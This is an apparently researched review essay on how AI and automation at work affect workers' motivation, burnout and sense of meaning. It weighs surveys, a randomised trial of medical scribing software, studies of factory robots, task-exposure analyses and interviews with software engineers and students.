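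*Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* reports a 2026 survey of employed American adults. It counts how many of 11 kinds of task people used AI for, and 48% used it for none. People who used AI for more kinds of task were more satisfied with their lives, by 0.10 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the number of kinds. This rose to 0.11 after adjustment for demographic characteristics, socioeconomic status, region, occupation and working from home, so the link isn't just due to AI users having better-paid jobs. However, it accounts for only about 1% of the differences in life satisfaction, and an optimistic temperament could explain it.

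Temperament is a problem for all these surveys, as it was for the older surveys of employees. Leaving a few weeks between the questionnaires should reduce the influence of a good or bad day, but not the influence of people's general cheerfulness or lasting enthusiasm for AI.

Most measures of AI use don't distinguish automation from augmentation. An analyst who has AI check her forecasts and a colleague who approves AI's forecasts could both say they use AI very often. If AI helps the analyst and harms her colleague, a survey could find no effect, or a positive one because it included more people like the analyst.

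The choice of measure may even reverse the result. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* analyses data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. Its measure of exposure includes software that employers use to allocate work and track employees, whereas the American survey counted tasks for which people used AI themselves. European employees with more exposure were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt less financially secure. The contrast fits self-determination theory, in which surveillance tends to be controlling, but the two surveys differ in many other ways, and the European data don't show that a loss of autonomy was responsible.

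### Following employees for a month

Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, surveyed 313 employees in four parts of China twice, a month apart. Their study is one of the few on AI at work to measure intrinsic motivation directly, with statements such as "Because I enjoy the work itself", but it did not measure the three psychological needs.

Wang and Li found that heavier AI use in the first month predicted lower motivation in the second (β = −0.11) among people who had started with similar motivation and burnout. Heavier use also predicted more burnout (β = 0.11), though it explained only about 1% of the differences between people beyond what the other measures explained.

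The results differed across the three components of burnout. Heavier AI users later felt less effective in their profession (β = 0.30) and somewhat more cynical about their work (β = 0.12), but they weren't reliably more exhausted. Feeling less effective is closer to frustration of the need for competence than to overload. If AI were harming people mainly by overloading them, exhaustion should have appeared first.

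In the healthcare survey, heavier users felt more competent, which seems to contradict this finding. But the healthcare professionals rated how capable they felt *when using AI*, whereas Wang and Li asked about people's work as a whole. A consultant may well feel highly capable when using AI and still doubt what she adds to the job.

The negative result for motivation is fragile because it became significant only after Wang and Li adjusted for the other measures. Without that adjustment, first-month AI use had almost no correlation with second-month motivation (−0.07, not significant). There can be good reasons for such a difference, but it means that heavy users as a group didn't report much less enjoyment than other people. With only two questionnaires, the researchers also can't fully separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

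Burnout may also lead people to use AI more. In the main analysis, people with more burnout in the first month used AI more in the second, perhaps because they no longer had the energy to do the work themselves. In an alternative analysis, this link was weaker and no longer significant, while AI use still predicted lower motivation.

Wang and Li asked about heavy reliance on AI, with statements that included using it for most of one's job functions and spending most of one's time working with it. Zhang and colleagues asked how often people used AI or started an interaction with it. Both studies could be right, since frequent use might make work more pleasant while relying on AI for most of the job makes it duller. Testing this would require asking the same employees both sets of questions.

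### Fear of replacement

AI could also affect people who hardly use it, if they expect it to replace them. A study published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026 surveyed 337 employees in information and communication technology in China. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), those who worried more that new technology would replace them were more inclined to overwork. The link was stronger among people who found their work more meaningful. A month later, the people inclined to overwork reported more signs of burnout.

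SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) says that the perceived risk of displacement "drives burnout" through "defensive workaholism". The study's design can't establish this, because participants rated their fear and their overwork in the same questionnaire. A struggling employer could have caused both, or exhausted people could have become more fearful. As Kommersant points out, the researchers measured burnout only in the second questionnaire, so nobody knows whether it had changed.

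Self-determination theory would predict defensive overwork from some employees under threat. An analyst who stays late to prove that software can't replace her is acting from controlled motivation, whether she fears for her salary or for her self-respect. The result for meaningful work is more surprising, because one might expect people who care about their work to cope better. Perhaps they have more to lose. But the study did not measure why people overworked, and some may have done so because they loved their jobs.

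Yamada (2026), an economist at Keio University, tried to isolate the effect of anxiety about AI among Japanese workers. Anxious people may be less engaged for many reasons, so Yamada used two indices of how exposed each occupation is to AI and automation as instruments. An instrument changes the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. The idea is that people in exposed occupations worry more about AI for reasons unrelated to their personality. Yamada estimated that anxiety about AI lowered engagement and the sense that work is meaningful, and made people more inclined to leave their jobs, except for middle-aged workers, who tended to stay.

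Exposed occupations differ from others in more than how much their workers worry, which weakens the method. Many consist largely of routine clerical tasks, which could be dull with or without AI. If so, the method overestimates the effect of anxiety on boredom.

Even so, findings about fear of AI are more consistent than findings about its use. *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, a scoping review, finds that workers' awareness that AI could replace them is consistently associated with more stress and lower well-being, often through job insecurity and workload. Some of that consistency may again come from temperament, since people who worry about AI probably worry about other things too. Fear of losing one's income is also a different problem from no longer enjoying the work, though both can reduce engagement.

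### Industrial robots in Europe

The closest earlier test of whether automation frustrates the three needs concerns factory robots. In *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023) combined surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with records of how many robots each industry had. This avoids several problems of the AI surveys, because the measure of automation doesn't depend on what workers report and individual workers don't decide how many robots their industry buys. The questions about relatedness also concern help and support from colleagues and managers.

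Industries may still buy robots for reasons that also affect workers directly. For example, a crisis in the German car industry could lead managers both to automate and to supervise workers more closely. The closer supervision would reduce workers' autonomy, but robots would appear to be the cause. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used robot adoption in the same industry in the other countries as an instrument. The growth of robots in French, Spanish and Swedish car plants predicts their growth in German ones but shouldn't reflect a purely German crisis.

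Doubling robotisation lowers the meaningfulness of work by an estimated 0.9% and autonomy by an estimated 1%. The estimates for competence (0.6%) and relatedness (0.3%) are smaller and less robust. These percentages are hard to interpret because each outcome is a constructed score with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A fall of 1% from the average is half a point, or 0.05 standard deviations.

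The paper argues that such effects add up. It estimates that workers in food and drink manufacturing would lose 6.8% of their work's meaningfulness and 7.5% of their autonomy if their industry adopted as many robots as carmakers. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation scales up the estimate for a small change in proportion to a 750% increase in robots. The statistical model uses a roughly logarithmic measure of robotisation, so each doubling has about the same effect. A 750% increase is about three doublings, which implies losses nearer 2% or 3%.

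The main analysis adjusts for country, year and occupation, but not for lasting differences between industries. Car plants, for example, may have given workers little freedom in every country long before the period studied. The instrument, robot adoption abroad, can't correct for this because it is high in the same industries. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that different kinds of people choose to work in different industries.

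The results vary in ways that fit the theory fairly well. Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. Those who worked with computers lost none, and contact with customers seemed to reduce the loss. Meaningfulness fell by about the same amount regardless of people's tasks, education or age.

In the 2021 survey, the effect on autonomy was positive. Workers may have learned to benefit from the robots by then. The sample may also explain the result, since 54% of respondents that year had a degree or similar qualification, compared with about 30% in earlier years, and many educated people gained freedom over their work during the pandemic. Each survey had different respondents, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

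Studies that follow the same people over several years disagree about how robots affect workers. Nikolova and colleagues describe two that used the same long-running German survey. One compared people with themselves over time and found that their mental health worsened as their industries adopted robots, largely because they feared for their jobs. The other found no effect on mental health or job satisfaction. In Norway, researchers found that robots made workers more afraid of being replaced, which lowered their job satisfaction, mainly among the low-skilled.

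The finding that people who worked with computers kept their autonomy may not hold for knowledge workers facing generative AI. Nikolova and colleagues interpret computer work as being in control of the machine. That was a fair description of an analyst's work in 2015, but generative AI can do much of this work itself, which may put the analyst closer to the position of a factory worker with repetitive tasks. Autonomy in this study also means choosing the order, method and speed of one's tasks, which is narrower than willingly endorsing what one does.

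### Which tasks the machine takes over

In *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023) found that factory robots in 20 European countries reduced physically demanding tasks, but workers didn't shift to more challenging ones. Employers therefore can't assume that automation will free people for better work.

*Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, includes trials of software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the notes. In one American trial, 66 practitioners started using it at different times, in random order. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). In a larger study without random assignment, the proportion of clinicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39% after they began using such software.

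Because the order was random, the first result can't merely reflect happier practitioners choosing the software, which makes it better evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys of AI use. But practitioners knew they were using the software, and some of their relief may have come from its novelty or from seeing their employer do something about paperwork. Lower burnout also doesn't prove that they enjoyed medicine more.

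These trials conflict with Wang and Li's finding that AI use predicts more burnout. Random assignment makes the trials stronger evidence, but they also involved a different use of AI. The practitioners used it for one clerical task and still made the diagnosis themselves, whereas the heaviest users in Wang and Li's survey relied on AI for most of their job. The American and European surveys differ in a similar way, because one counted the tasks people used AI for and the other included being tracked by it. In the robot study, workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, while those who worked with computers kept it. These results fit the idea that people benefit when AI does their chores and are worse off when it does or directs the main part of their work, though none of the surveys tested it directly.

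A hospital could test it by introducing diagnostic software in the same staggered, random order. Before and after getting the software, staff would need to rate their autonomy, competence and relatedness in their work as a whole, using questions that don't mention AI.

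## Surveys of what workers value and which tasks AI reaches

The argument that automation threatens motivation assumes that people get more from work than pay, and that AI can take over the parts they value. Surveys support the first assumption fairly well, though most people say they would accept less than their current salary to stop working. The evidence for the second is weaker, partly because much of it consists of a language model's predictions about what workers enjoy.

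### Why people say they work

For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Those with jobs rated how important various features of work were to them. Jacobs then sorted most of these workers into four types by which group of features they rated highest.

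| Type | Features | Share of classified workers | Would refuse 120% of salary to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose or fulfilment, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging, meeting people | 23% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Status or recognition | 17% | 17% |

The mix of worker types hardly varies with income. About a third of both low and high earners belong to the intrinsic type. Countries differ more, with 38% of Americans in the transactional type compared with 19% of Danes. The Indian results are hard to generalise because 77% of that sample had a degree.

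Three-quarters of the classified workers belong to one of the non-monetary types, but this figure is generous because of how Jacobs broke ties. Nearly a third of the classified workers gave their highest rating to two or three types, and Jacobs assigned each of them to the tied type that the fewest workers had rated that highly. At the top of the scale, this is never the transactional type, so an analyst who calls both her pension and her sense of purpose very important doesn't count as working for pay. Still, even if every tie included pay, at least four in ten workers rated something else above it.

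The intrinsic type also differs from intrinsic motivation. A sense of purpose and a wish to contribute to society are closer to identified regulation, and none of the features was enjoyment of the work itself. Someone of this type could find her job important but dull. The survey shows that many people care about their work for reasons other than money, but not how many would do it because they enjoy it.

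### The price of quitting

Jacobs next asked workers whether they would quit if they received a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary and kept their benefits. The offer rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. A slight majority would have quit by 80%, and about three-quarters by 100%. But 20% refused even 120%, and high earners were about as likely to refuse as low earners.

So most people would take a pay cut to stop working. This only partly weakens the threat argument, because people who stop working also get their time back. An analyst might accept 80% of her salary to spend more time with her children, and still enjoy forecasting more than anything else she does at the office. If AI takes over the forecasting and she keeps her job, she loses the work she most enjoys and gets no extra time with her children.

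Not everyone who refused loves their work. Even among the transactional type, 14% refused, and some people may have refused because they distrust any guarantee or expect a promotion. But expected pay rises can't be the main explanation, because workers under 30, who have the most rises ahead of them, asked for less than workers over 55 (an average of 73% of salary against 78%, among those who accepted an offer). The question was also hypothetical, so people who refused gave up no actual money.

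Among people who accepted an offer, the intrinsic type asked for only 1.85 percentage points more than the transactional type, after adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics. That comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the intrinsic type refused most often. Including them raises the difference to between 4.6 and 5.8 points in Jacobs's more cautious estimates, or roughly $2,700 to $3,500 a year on a salary of $60,000. Some people evidently attach extra value to their work, but the monetary value is modest.

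### People who expect AI to replace them

About 37% of the workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. Workers who thought this more likely asked for less money to quit. For each standard deviation increase in perceived likelihood, the amount they asked for fell by 2.1 percentage points of salary among the transactional type, 3.4 among the intrinsic type and 4.0 among the community type.

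This is roughly what Gans's model predicts, since in it a job means less to people once a machine could do it, and those who care most about meaning have the most to lose. But the same pattern could appear even if AI had not changed how anyone feels about their work.

People who expect to lose their jobs have a good reason to accept a guaranteed income, because it insures them. Suppose an analyst values her job at 110, of which 100 is pay and 10 is meaning, while her colleague values his at 100, all of it pay. Both come to believe they have a one in five chance of losing their jobs to AI and ending up in a position worth 50. Staying is now worth 98 to her and 90 to him, so the lowest guaranteed income she would accept to leave has fallen by 12 and his by 10. Hers has fallen further because she has more to lose, although her work means as much to her as it did before. These numbers are invented,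 but they show that insurance alone could produce a steeper fall among people who value their work for its own sake.

The influence could also run the other way. Someone who is bored by her job may want little money to leave it and also think that a machine could easily do it. Or a gloomy temperament could explain both answers. Jacobs adjusted for age, income, occupation and other characteristics, but acknowledges that a single survey can't establish the direction of influence.

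The steeper fall among the intrinsic type is uncertain, because the difference from the transactional type is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant in either group when Jacobs analyses younger and older workers separately. This analysis again omits the people who refused every offer.

Not everyone who expects replacement seems to dread it. Among workers who expected AI to replace their own job, 44% of the intrinsic type thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of the transactional type. To help separate the explanations, an employer could guarantee everyone's job and then show a random half of the staff a convincing demonstration of AI doing their work. If the demonstration made people enjoy the work less, insurance couldn't be the reason.

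### Paying to do science

Survey answers about money are weaker evidence than differences in real salaries. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists, some of whom received several offers before accepting one.

Stern compared the job offers that each biologist had received and found that jobs with more opportunity to do science paid less. This held for jobs outside universities too. The result depends critically on comparing offers to the same person. Employers may offer the most able biologists both more money and more freedom to do research, so comparing the salaries of different biologists would hide the lower pay that comes with that freedom.

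Stern's result is more directly relevant to AI than the question about quitting, because the biologists would be working in either case. Employers could apparently pay biologists less if the job included an activity the biologists wanted to do. If AI took over that activity, the biologists would have a worse job at the same salary.

But the lower pay doesn't show whether biologists want to do science because they enjoy it or because they want publications that bring them recognition and a better salary later. Biologists have also spent years training for research, so they probably value it more than most employees value any one part of their jobs.

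### Which tasks are exposed

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, examined whether AI reaches the tasks people like. They took task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. On Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, they recruited 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well from their own occupations. The workers rated 171 tasks in total, using 33 statements such as "This task makes me feel happy and positive".

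Since 171 tasks are a small part of the economy, Ranjit and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. For each task, they told the model to answer as a worker in the relevant occupation.

They counted a task as exposed if it scored in the top quarter of an index that Septiandri and colleagues had built from AI patents. The main comparison covered 3,179 exposed and 2,349 unexposed tasks in computer-based work. Seven of the 33 statements showed a statistically significant difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

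| What the statement was about | Exposed tasks compared with unexposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Needing new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 |
| Freedom in how to do the task | +0.11 |
| Feeling socially supported and connected | −0.11 |
| Building relationships | −0.15 |
| Responding to other people's emotions | −0.21 |
| Benefiting from contact in person | −0.23 |

AI seems to reach tasks that support enjoyment and autonomy somewhat more often than other tasks, and tasks that support relatedness somewhat less often. For example, an analyst might lose a forecast she liked making but keep her meetings with the trustees.

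The differences are small. The difference in happiness is 0.2 standard deviations, so the average exposed task would make people happier than about 58% of unexposed tasks, where 50% would mean no difference. Differences in whether a task felt meaningful or gave a sense of accomplishment didn't meet the threshold. The results are evidence against the hope that AI will take over only dull tasks, but they are weak evidence that it will mainly take over enjoyable ones.

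Patents are also a doubtful guide to exposure because they record what inventors want to protect, which may differ from what software does well or what employers buy. The index dates from 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that many of the tasks it ranks low are probably exposed now. The comparison matters less as AI improves, because if AI can do most computer-based tasks, it can do the enjoyable ones whether or not the index slightly overrepresents them.

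### Can GPT-4o tell what workers enjoy?

GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points on the five-point scale, and workers differed from each other by about 1.0. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. If GPT-4o's ratings reflect the common belief that creative work makes people happy, they will show that pattern whatever workers feel.

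Ranjit and colleagues defend the method by showing that adding GPT-4o's ratings to the workers' raised a measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. They also shuffled GPT-4o's ratings at random between tasks, which should have made them useless, but adding these still raised agreement by about three-quarters as much. The unshuffled ratings did significantly better, so they contained some information about the tasks, but most of the improvement came from adding another set of numbers with a similar spread.

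One of the largest disagreements between workers and GPT-4o was over drafting wills, contracts and similar documents. Lawyers were close to neutral on whether this work was pointless, while GPT-4o's ratings put it at the very bottom of the pointlessness scale. The model seems to have rated how much the documents matter to clients and missed how bureaucratic the work can feel. It also rated the value of tasks, and how far they help people flourish, more uniformly and generally higher than workers did. An overly positive view of work would exaggerate what people stand to lose.

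The workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks are a better test. Exposed tasks again scored higher for happiness and freedom, and the four social differences were in the same direction as before. But the difference for creativity, the largest in GPT-4o's ratings, did not appear. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o overestimated the novelty, since the workers had done the tasks and GPT-4o rated them from one-sentence descriptions.

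Even this test is limited. Most tasks had ratings from only three or four people. Ranjit and colleagues also selected tasks partly for their estimated exposure, so the sample may include few that are clearly unexposed. People who do surveys on Prolific tend to be comfortable with technology, and this could affect which tasks they enjoy.

### Tasks that workers want to give away

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, some of the same researchers also asked the same 202 workers how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026). They measured how pointless each task felt using five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change".

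The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. A one-standard-deviation increase in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that AI would need less human help with pointless tasks. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that felt most pointless, and planning fundraising events was among the least. Ratings also varied between tasks in the same job. One nurse rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful.

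Pointless tasks are not always unpleasant, however. An analyst may enjoy perfecting a chart that nobody looks at, and hate checking figures that pensions depend on. Ghia and colleagues measured something close to the absence of identified regulation, so their result doesn't show how willingly people would give up tasks they enjoy. Workers also gave both answers in the same survey, so a bad day could have affected both.

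Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, had earlier asked workers about 844 tasks and also found that they mainly wanted to offload burdensome or low-value work, though attitudes varied considerably between sectors. According to Ranjit and colleagues' summary of the study, workers were comfortable with AI handling information and preferred to concentrate on dealing with people and organising work. That division of work would not suit an analyst who took the job because she likes data.

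Shao and colleagues also compared what workers wanted automated with how people were using language models. The ten occupations with the greatest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use, which they see as a mismatch between what workers want and where AI is used. They may well be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations. Some of those workers may also have had employers who banned the software, or tasks that it did badly in early 2025.

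These surveys are consistent with the finding that AI reaches enjoyable tasks, because they measured what workers want, while the patent index measures what might be technically possible. Most people would presumably be content if AI took over only the tasks they chose to give it, but the threat comes from somebody else making that choice.

### From exposure to loss

A high exposure score doesn't mean that anyone has stopped doing the task. The analyst loses her forecast only if the pension fund adopts the software and uses it to make the forecast rather than to check hers. Even then, she may be no worse off if she gets equally absorbing work. None of the surveys measured how often employers adopt the software, how often it replaces workers on a task, or how often those workers get equally absorbing work.

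Ranjit and colleagues cite an early estimate that AI could do fewer than 2% of tasks without human oversight. AI has since improved too much for that estimate to be reassuring. Whether people keep the tasks they enjoy will depend more on what employers decide than on the limits of the software.

Task descriptions also combine things people like with things they don't. One of the exposed tasks, an art director's "basic layout design", includes both coming up with an idea for a page and adjusting the type size. If AI adjusts the type and the art director still has the ideas, the task becomes more fun. It may stop being fun if AI produces the whole layout and the art director corrects it, but the exposure score is the same in both cases.

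People who can choose how they do a task should be better able to keep the part they enjoy, which would make it less worrying that such tasks are more exposed to AI. But Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, software vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate, often to save time or money. They recommend giving workers a say in these decisions and designing software that asks people for two or three ideas of their own before it drafts anything. They haven't tested this design, though it resembles the one that let Hosanagar and Ahn's students plan their own stories.

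Exposure scores can also understate a loss, because they treat tasks as separate. Explaining a forecast to trustees in person is the kind of task AI reaches least. An analyst may enjoy it largely because the forecast is hers and she can defend every step. If software makes the forecast, she still presents it, but it is no longer her own work.

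## Interviews and case studies inside workplaces

Many software engineers already present work that AI has mostly done. The AI company Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026). Anthropic is not a typical employer, but 84% of developers in a large 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI tools or planned to, according to *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026).

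Researchers who want to know how knowledge work feels as AI automates parts of it have mostly interviewed a few dozen people at a time, often volunteers from a single employer. These interviews can show that an experience exists and suggest how it comes about, but they can't show how common it is, and they are poor evidence that AI caused it. A single case can also refute a generalisation. For example, one keen AI user who misses her old work is enough to disprove the claim that only people who dislike AI suffer from its introduction.

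### A Danish software company

Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at a Danish company they call SoftHouse, about a year after it began introducing AI. SoftHouse has 1,200 employees and makes software for public health, government administration and taxation, where mistakes can have legal or safety consequences. It started with GitHub Copilot, dropped it after three months because engineers complained about the quality of its code, and switched to Claude. Ten interviewees were software engineers, and the others were managers, testers and architects, who design the overall structure of software. Nearly all had worked in the industry for at least ten years.

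The researchers identified five psychological costs.

| Cost | What people described | Engineers who mentioned it | Others who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Skills and routines going out of date before they could settle | 10 of 10 | 6 of 11 |
| Accountability anxiety | Having to vouch for results they couldn't fully explain | 10 of 10 | 3 of 11 |
| Craft identity disruption | AI doing the work that had made them who they were professionally | 10 of 10 | 1 of 11 |
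| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Less pride, ownership and enjoyment | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Cognitive load intensification | The effort of checking what AI had produced | 7 of 10 | 1 of 11 |

One engineer had worked hard to get good at keyboard shortcuts and at finding his way around the company's code. He had enjoyed these mechanical parts of programming, and now they hardly mattered. This is a loss of intrinsic motivation in the strict sense. Another engineer said writing code had become "a very intimate part of myself", but now he prompts an AI and reads the result.

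AI could relieve one worry and create another. An engineer had to make notifications work on both Android phones and iPhones but didn't know how. Knowing that Claude would analyse the problem and propose solutions spared him the stress of facing it the next day, but he then worried whether the solution would work and whether he could stand behind it. Alami and colleagues interpret this anxiety as frustrated autonomy, since people can't fully endorse work they don't understand. It looks at least as much like a frustrated need for competence, because the engineer doubted his ability to judge the code.

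Alami and colleagues think AI does the most harm when it takes over the activities through which people exercise their expertise. Engineers had exercised theirs by writing code, and AI now wrote it for them. One tester, by contrast, used AI to find gaps in her tests and said she really liked working with it. This explanation fits the survey evidence that people fare worse when AI does the main part of their job. But the sample included only three testers and three architects, and one architect only partly fits the explanation. He was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes but complained that AI was taking away all the fun parts of his work.

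Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI, and people who used it sparingly had usually run into legal restrictions or couldn't find a use for it. Three of the engineers were advanced users who had AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, and all three described losing some of their craft and satisfaction. Such losses did not come from resistance to AI, so a manager who treated these complaints as reluctance to change and responded with more training would probably miss the problem.

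The study is much weaker evidence on whether the costs outweighed the benefits. The researchers set out to find psychological costs, and they asked people about their concerns, the reasons for them and how they were coping. Most employees could name a concern about almost any change at work. The published parts of the interview guide contain no question about what had become more enjoyable. Twelve participants later read a report of the findings and generally recognised their own experience in it. This suggests that the researchers understood them correctly, but not that the costs outweighed the benefits. One of the twelve said that colleagues had discussed some of these matters over lunch but had never confronted them openly.

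### Targets without clear rules

SoftHouse encouraged its staff to use AI but didn't require it. But the company also introduced a five-level "AI maturity" scale, from novice to running AI agents. Employees assessed themselves, and the company wanted them to reach the upper levels.

Managers tended to see the scale as a record of progress. The head of one business unit said many developers had reached level 3 or 4 and one hadn't written a line of code for a month. Some staff felt threatened by it. A test manager found the measuring offensive and uncomfortable, and thought news of AI-related layoffs was making people use AI out of fear. An engineer said the company was pushing his department towards level 4.

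A scale like this could be informative if an engineer used it privately to decide what to learn next. But at least some people at SoftHouse found it controlling. Anyone who used AI mainly to avoid losing their job was acting from external regulation.

The company was much less clear about what it allowed. A year into the programme, it was still working on a comprehensive AI policy, and clients had different rules about their data. Some employees avoided AI because they didn't know what was allowed, and one engineer was reluctant to tell colleagues about his experiments for the same reason. In Ryan and Deci's terms, SoftHouse seems to have come close to control without structure, because it pressured employees to use AI but gave them few clear rules for using it.

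SoftHouse missed its goal of having half its engineers adopt AI in the first year. Pressure to adopt AI may have been partly to blame, but so may restrictions in clients' contracts and a shortage of good uses for it in testing. Alami and colleagues argue that AI itself caused the psychological harm and that the company's targets made it worse. Several participants saw it that way, but a study of one company can't show how they would have felt without the targets.

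### How the staff coped

People at SoftHouse tried to keep control by reviewing the AI's plans before it acted and checking its code line by line, which took a lot of effort. One engineer said the work would go much faster if he and his colleagues weren't responsible for the code.

Others tried to protect their skills. One engineer began each day by coding without AI because "if you don't use it, you lose it", and another set aside time to do the same. This resembles the free-choice measure, since nobody required them to write code by hand. But their stated reason was to stay competent, so the habit is better evidence of identified regulation than of enjoyment. Their concern was reasonable, because programmers with AI learned less in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

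Some people redefined their job as delivering software that worked or guarding its overall design, and decided that writing code had only been a means to that. This could keep the job meaningful without making it more fun. Others had found no remedy and put up with the loss, or looked for the enjoyment of coding outside work. When the researchers asked one engineer how he dealt with the extra mental burden, he answered, "I don't. I just keep going".

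Most of these strategies require some freedom. An engineer can start the day with an hour of manual coding only if nobody minds the lost time. Alami and colleagues point out that employers who prescribe exactly how staff use AI may leave them fewer ways to cope.

### Students who called their work empty

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied students who were still learning the craft that experienced engineers could lose. They surveyed 43 students in a third-year software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada and held focus groups with eight project teams. Each team spent the autumn term of 2025 designing and building a web application, and the teachers encouraged them to use AI.

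In one focus group, a student called four months of prompting "pointless". Another agreed and said they felt no pride in the work and were emotionally disconnected from it. A third said it didn't feel like their own work, and a fourth later called making the application "kind of empty".

Cassee and colleagues trace this emptiness to a loss of judgement. Nearly half the students had never done any web development, and the first deadlines were tight. Some used AI to set up the basic structure of their application and then couldn't understand the code. When something broke, they asked the AI to fix it or tried a different AI, but still didn't understand the code. The researchers suggest that the deadlines frustrated the students' need for autonomy, while working with a system that seemed more capable than they were frustrated their need for competence. Students who had started out wanting to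 learn useful skills came to work only to pass, or stopped seeing any point in the project.

The explanation is plausible for many of these students, but not for the one who called prompting pointless. That student had used almost all the same tools in an earlier work placement, reviewed all the code that the AI produced, and knew how to fix it. The student's judgement was apparently intact. Perhaps the work felt pointless because it lacked the programming itself, as it did for the engineers at SoftHouse.

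Other causes are possible. Some students thought the project had no purpose, with or without AI, and the researchers had no comparison class working without AI. People in a group discussion also tend to build on what the last speaker said, so agreement among four students is weaker evidence than if each had expressed the same view in a separate interview.

Some students recovered their interest or at least their sense of control. Halfway through the course, the teachers had relaxed the deadlines and taught a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One student used the lighter workload to research things instead of asking AI to do them. A team whose AI-written application had "failed spectacularly" spent three hours together watching tutorials on the software framework it used, and then relied on AI less. Probably the clearest sign of returning intrinsic motivation in the study came from another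 student, who became better at managing AI and, as a result, wanted to write more of the code by hand.

Some students felt more capable without cutting back on AI. One still relied on it heavily in the second half, when time pressure continued, but felt more in control after learning to keep each conversation short and limited to one problem. Others asked the AI for a plan, which they edited before any coding began, or had it work in small steps they could test.

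Hardly any of this unhappiness appeared in the course's multiple-choice surveys, where almost all the students said that AI saved time or helped their team. Cassee and colleagues conclude that such surveys are poor at detecting what the students went through. That is true of their questions, which covered saving time, learning, team goals, checking the AI's output and AI's influence on design decisions, but not whether students enjoyed the project or cared about it. A few statements from the interest/enjoyment scale might well have revealed the problem.

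Frenzel-Piasentin and colleagues held focus groups with knowledge workers in several industries, and use the term "competence authenticity" when describing how AI can separate people's performance from their sense of mastery. The students' experience illustrates this, since a student can hand in a working application without feeling able to build one.

### Relief, reach and directing the work

Anthropic's staff gave a more positive account, although they missed some of the same things. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive.

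Many employees gave Claude the tasks they found boring. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One employee said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. People who can choose which tasks to hand over keep the work they enjoy and lose the drudgery, as the optimists hoped.

But the same figure implies that they would have enjoyed the other 56%. Since they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, roughly a third of all their work was enjoyable and either shared with Claude or left to it. This calculation is crude because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points and had no category for tasks that people neither liked nor disliked. Sharing a task also doesn't necessarily make it less enjoyable, and more than half the staff said they could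 fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Claude also let people do work they couldn't or wouldn't have done before. They estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would otherwise have gone undone, including experiments that would have taken too long and small tools nobody had time to make. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem, and found this exciting and more creative. Engineers took on unfamiliar kinds of programming that had previously made them nervous.

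Being able to do more kinds of work with AI doesn't always make people feel more competent. A backend engineer built a complicated user interface with Claude, and the company's designers were amazed. The engineer told them that Claude had done it, saying "I just prompted it." According to self-determination theory, the designers' praise should have done little for the engineer's intrinsic motivation, because the engineer credited Claude with the work.

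Some people took satisfaction in directing the work. One had expected to be scared or bored by this point, but was excited about how much more was now possible. This employee had always thought they enjoyed writing code, but realised they "actually just enjoy what [they] get out of writing code". Another found working through drafts more fun with Claude than with people, because they could be pickier with Claude.

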